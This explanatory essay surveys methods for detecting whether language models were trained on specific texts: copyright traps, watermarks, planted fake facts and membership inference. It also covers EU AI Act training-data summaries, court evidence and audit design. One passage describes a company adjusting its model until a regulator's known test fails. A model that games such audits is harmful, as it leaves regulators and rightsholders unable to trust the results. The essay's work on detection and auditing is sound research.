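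Quality filters may also remove traps. Meeus and colleagues reported that the rule-based and perplexity filters they considered didn't affect their traps, but the 2024 version of *Mosaic Memory* leaves the wider range of filters to future research. The strangest traps leave the strongest trace, but they also look most like the rubbish that filters are meant to remove. A determined developer can probably remove traps, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge, and publishing the method makes this easier. Traps are therefore more useful for detecting training use by careless developers than by those trying to hide it.

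The scoring formula uses the probability the model gave each token, which many commercial services withhold, so an owner who can only read a chatbot's answers can't run the test as the group designed it. The owner also has to plant the trap before the developer collects the work. If a book is already in the training data, adding a trap to a new edition helps only if developers collect that edition.

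### What came after

Wei, Wang and Jia developed their data watermarks while the group was developing copyright traps. The simplest version adds the same random string of characters to every document in a collection. The owner then compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings, a test whose false positive rate is known in advance.

Wei and colleagues also tested the idea on a very large model without training one. Programmers often post hashes, which are long, random-looking strings of letters and digits that software computes from a file. Many of these were in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred about 90 times or more, at a false positive rate of 5%. Some of the longest were unmistakable after 12 occurrences.

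That is far fewer than 1,000 copies. BLOOM is about 135 times the size of CroissantLLM, and larger models generally memorise more. How the copies were spread may also have mattered. Two of the long hashes left only a weak trace despite many occurrences, and both were repeated many times within one document. The group put all 1,000 copies of each trap in one book, so a typical stretch of text that CroissantLLM processed at once would have held about ten. A model can predict the later copies in a stretch from the first one, without memorising the trap. A news site that places one copy on each of 1,000 pages might get a stronger trace.

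Other researchers have tried to do without repetition. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, have a language model rewrite each document several times, with a slightly different hidden bias in word choice each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others. For each document $i$, the test takes the difference

$$d_i = \text{perplexity}(\text{public version}) - \text{average perplexity}(\text{private versions})$$

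and asks whether the differences are negative on average by more than chance would allow. Combining many documents lets the test pick up traces that would be invisible in any one of them.

Rastogi and colleagues further trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four sets of test questions, with each question appearing only once. Ordinary membership inference attacks did no better than guessing, but STAMP detected all four sets. The probability of such results by chance ranged from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 150,000. The researchers also ran the kind of word-count check that had exposed the flaw in the 2023 test. It could usually distinguish a human original from a machine rewrite but not one rewrite from another, so both sides of the comparison have to be rewrites. The owner must therefore publish the machine's wording, which may be acceptable for exam questions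 but hardly for a poem.

Cui and colleagues designed a trap to survive filtering and work on closed models. They invent a fact, such as a dish called Heritage Pie that comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya, and describe it in many differently worded documents. Their texts passed all three deduplication filters they tried, including one designed to catch planted text. The owner can then ask the model which country Heritage Pie comes from and compare the answer with random alternatives, without access to the model's probabilities. The main experiments used a small model with 160 million parameters and 100 million tokens of data, where detection at every document length required 256 planted documents. The trace weakened as they increased the training data to a billion tokens. The method also requires publishers to put false statements online in the hope that AI models will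 learn them, which is an awkward requirement for a newspaper.

More variants have followed. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces selected words with rarer synonyms. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) looks for signs of watermarked text in a model's answers. It also works without token probabilities, but covers only data used in fine-tuning. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) returns to planting a few inconspicuous sequences before publication.

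The group's influence is easiest to see in this research. Cui and colleagues use traps as a baseline to outperform, and Rastogi and colleagues cite the finding about perplexity to explain why their watermarks help. The group released its code and in 2024 planned a tool for people without programming skills to generate and insert traps. Traps have also become a research tool. The *Nature Communications* study uses the same kind of planted text to measure how models memorise, which does not require hiding the text from a developer.

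AI benchmarks already use a similar device. BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions for language models, includes a unique string in its files. Unlike a copyright trap, the string is meant for developers to find, so that they can leave the questions out of their training data. Outsiders can also check later whether a model has learned the string.

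## Has the work influenced regulators and courts?

Public bodies have cited the group, but the citations that can be traced are to its other research, not to its tests of whether a language model was trained on a particular document. The AI Security and Privacy Lab's news page lists two citations by major institutions. The International AI Safety Report 2025, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cited a paper on finding the people whose records are most exposed when an organisation publishes synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate a real dataset. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, cited another paper in its opinion on AI models. That paper covers correlation inference attacks, which use a model to work out how variables in its training data are related.

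The same page mentions a motion to dismiss in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation*, a US case about location data from rented scooters. The motion mentions "Unique in the Crowd", a study of phone location data that de Montjoye published in 2013 while still at MIT. A mention in one party's motion doesn't mean that the judge relied on the study.

The AI Security and Privacy Lab claims more broadly on its home page that its work has informed reports by the United Nations, the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission, as well as briefs to the US Supreme Court, but it gives no references. One possible Commission report is *Competition policy for the digital era* (2019), but de Montjoye co-wrote it as an adviser, so it is weak evidence that officials took up the group's research. Parties and interested outsiders submit Supreme Court briefs, so a citation in one shows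 that advocates found the work useful but not that the justices accepted it. None of the policy citations on the news page, whose latest item is from November 2025, concerns copyright traps or the 2024 review of membership inference.

### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act is the rule closest to the group's subject. It requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. According to Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", and trade secrets should be protected.

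The form that providers must fill in is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July 2025. The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of large ones, meaning over 3% of all public data of that type used; a general description of the rest |
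| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any licences, and for what type of data |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known; otherwise a description |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, collection dates, types of content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers report the overall amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens".

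Providers don't have to list individual works in the template because, according to the Commission, such a list would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. A newspaper could look for its own domain, but a novelist whose book the provider got from a large file-sharing site would at best see that site's name. The Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer rightsholders' questions about unlisted domains.

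The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What developers have filed

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched exhaustively for their 2026 paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The number grew as enforcement approached, and by 7 August the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39. The lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December. It also listed 46 models that the lab believes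 need a summary but for which it could find none, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The lab grades summaries for transparency (is the information clear, complete and correct?) and usefulness (can people find it and act on it?). These are some of its grades:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
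| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades depend on the AI Accountability Lab's own reading of the law, and the lab campaigns for fuller disclosure. But the gap between small open developers and the largest companies is wide, and some of the omissions are easy to check. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most mentioned the Common Crawl archive without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained.

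OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) has the same gaps. Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names. The template asks for a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories such as legal and government resources, document-hosting services and "region-specific portals". The template's question about licensing agreements has two boxes, yes and no; OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked that. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, and doesn't explain how. An author reading this summary can't tell whether OpenAI scraped a particular site or used a particular book.

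The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests went to developers that had published no summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

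### Could detection fill the gap?

Even in a complete summary, every answer is self-asserted and no outsider audits it, as Maynard, who compiles the filings into a dataset, points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether a developer used specific works. An author who suspects that a summary omits something therefore has to find evidence elsewhere.

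Outside tests could in principle reveal training data that a developer left out of the summary required by the EU's AI Act. Traps on a news site, for example, could show that a model was trained on its pages. This makes the group's research relevant to the rule, but it isn't evidence that the group shaped it. The timing suggests that it didn't, because the European Parliament adopted a draft requiring a summary of copyrighted training data in June 2023, and the group published its first document-level test that October. The Commission's notice on the template for the summary cites laws and its own consultations, which drew more than 430 responses, but no research on detection. De Montjoye's advisory posts gave him access to senior officials, so informal influence is possible, but that access doesn't show that there was any.

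### Proposals to presume use

Some lawmakers want to shift the burden of proof instead. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), asks the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption. If a developer hasn't met its transparency duties, the law would assume that it used the protected works unless it proves otherwise. The Parliament also wants those duties to include an itemised list of every protected work, which is far more than the current template requires.

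An earlier version would have made the presumption irrebuttable, so that no evidence could overturn it. Communia welcomed the change as more proportionate in *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026). The resolution isn't binding. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get information, but took no position on the presumption.

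A French bill takes a different approach. It is triggered by any indication from a system's development, deployment or output that makes it plausible that a work was used, according to Maurel (2026) in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*. The Senate adopted the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, the French legal weekly *La Semaine Juridique* reported in *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026). It stalled in the National Assembly in May, which ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* attributes to the parliamentary calendar. By early June the Assembly's culture committee had approved it unchanged.

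The two designs would have opposite effects on the demand for detection. Under the French bill, an author might offer a membership inference result as the indication, which need only be "plausible", a much lower standard than proof. That standard may be too low for the tests that exist, because even the strongest attack is often wrong about the texts it ranks as most likely members. A court would have to decide whether such a result is good enough. Under the Parliament's version, the author needs no test, because the developer's failure to disclose triggers the presumption. In both cases, the developer would need good records to rebut the presumption, because a test that finds no trace wouldn't be enough.

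In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council funded by Meta, Biga (2026) opposes such a presumption as a major barrier to data access. Biga prefers the EU's current opt-out system and argues that copyright still protects authors when a model's output copies their work. It does, but that protection doesn't help an author whose work improved a model that never reproduces it.

The Parliament's resolution endorses something close to a copyright trap, though it mentions neither traps nor membership inference. It calls digital watermarking an "innovative and robust" tool and suggests requiring developers to preserve watermarks and provide tools to search for them in training material. Searching the training data is much easier than detecting a faint trace in a finished model, but it requires the developer's cooperation. "Robust" seems optimistic for text, since ordinary deduplication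 can remove repeated passages.

### How training use came to light in court

In the leading copyright cases, the parties have mostly argued over whether using the works for training was lawful. When claimants needed to prove that their works had been used, they did so with documents, admissions or copied output.

| Case | Main evidence of training use | Ruling or settlement |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US) | Company records and testimony | Training ruled fair use, June 2025; $1.5 billion settlement over pirated copies, September 2025 |
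| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US) | Meta's published paper, then internal documents | Meta won on fair use, June 2025 |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* (US) | Near-verbatim articles in output; inspection of training data under court supervision | Main claims allowed to proceed, April 2025 |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | Song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers | GEMA won in the first court, November 2025 |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK) | Partial admission; Getty watermarks in generated images | Getty lost its main remaining copyright claim, November 2025 |

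None of these outcomes depended on a membership inference attack or a copyright trap. In the United States, a claimant who gets past the first stage of a lawsuit can demand internal documents, which are far better evidence than a statistical score. Such documents showed, for example, that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. Maurel cites that case to argue that developers have not met the lawful-access condition of the EU's exception for text and data mining.

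*Kadrey* shows how much a test based on output can miss. Nobody disputed that Meta had trained its models on the authors' books, but even with prompts designed to extract the text, the models reproduced no more than about 50 words from any book. In *GEMA*, where the German music rights society sued over nine songs, the defendant's models reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Munich court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Zhang and colleagues consider this argument from data extraction sound.

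In the Getty case, the agency's watermark acted as something like an accidental trap. Getty puts the same watermark on millions of preview images, and Stability AI's model sometimes generated a distorted version of it. But Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, which even a perfect membership test couldn't have shown.

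The EU's Court of Justice has not yet settled whether training a chatbot on press articles is lawful. A Hungarian court has asked it whether such training counts as copying the articles and whether the text and data mining exception applies. Maurel expected a ruling in early 2027.

### A public accusation: the O'Reilly books

A test may be more useful before a lawsuit, when an author has no access to a company's documents. In April 2025 the AI Disclosures Project, a US research initiative, used one to accuse OpenAI of training on paywalled books. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, by Sruly Rosenblat, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, presents the results. The researchers used DE-COP rather than either of the Imperial group's methods. DE-COP is a multiple-choice quiz in which the model has to pick the original passage from four options, three of which are paraphrases. It requires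 only the model's answers, so it works on closed models.

They ran it on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books. They treated books published before a model's training cut-off as possible members of its training data, and later books as non-members. For each model, they measured how well the quiz results separated the two groups.

| Model | AUC, paywalled text | AUC, freely available text |
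|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The accusation rests on the high score for paywalled text. The researchers split the books by date, the same weakness that undid the group's 2023 test. They anticipated this problem and also tested GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cut-off, which scored about 0.5. If newer books were harder in the quiz, the smaller model should probably have shown a gap too. This control is better than many studies of post-hoc datasets offer, but it isn't conclusive, because a stronger model might detect differences that a weaker one misses.

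The researchers tested only 34 books, too few to measure a low false positive rate, so the result is weak evidence about any single title. Recognising a passage also doesn't show how OpenAI got it, and the researchers acknowledged that users might have pasted paywalled text into ChatGPT. Tim O'Reilly founded the publisher whose books they tested, which gave him a direct interest in the result. The study is a good reason to ask OpenAI for its records, but it doesn't establish that the company bypassed a paywall.

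### Why tests work better alongside records

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that regulators shouldn't rely on membership inference alone. In *Am I a Member?*, a talk at Cambridge, Papernot (2026) treats regulation as a principal-agent problem, in which the regulator depends on the company it audits, which knows more than it does. The argument concerns claims that a model satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect it, and claims that a company has made a model "unlearn" certain data.

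A company that knows which attack the regulator will run in such an audit could adjust its model until that attack fails. The regulator would then certify a model that still leaks under a stronger attack. Papernot proposes requiring guarantees from the training algorithm, with cryptography that lets third parties verify them. This would suit privacy claims better than copyright disputes, where an author wants to know what went into the training data.

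Access to records is the more direct way to answer that question. An inspector who could draw random documents from the training set, and comparable ones that the developer had randomly held out, would have the labelled examples that outsiders lack. The inspector could then measure a test's average false positive rate on the model in dispute, though the rate for one unusual book might still differ.

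Testing also helps check the records, which may be incomplete or wrong. A regulator could have traps placed on many websites that have opted out of AI training, keep an unpublished twin of each trap, and test new models on both. If a developer's records listed none of those sites but its model assigned clearly higher probability to the published traps than to their twins, the regulator would have evidence, with a known error rate, that the records were incomplete. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models, so it might not have to rely on what it can learn from a public chatbot.
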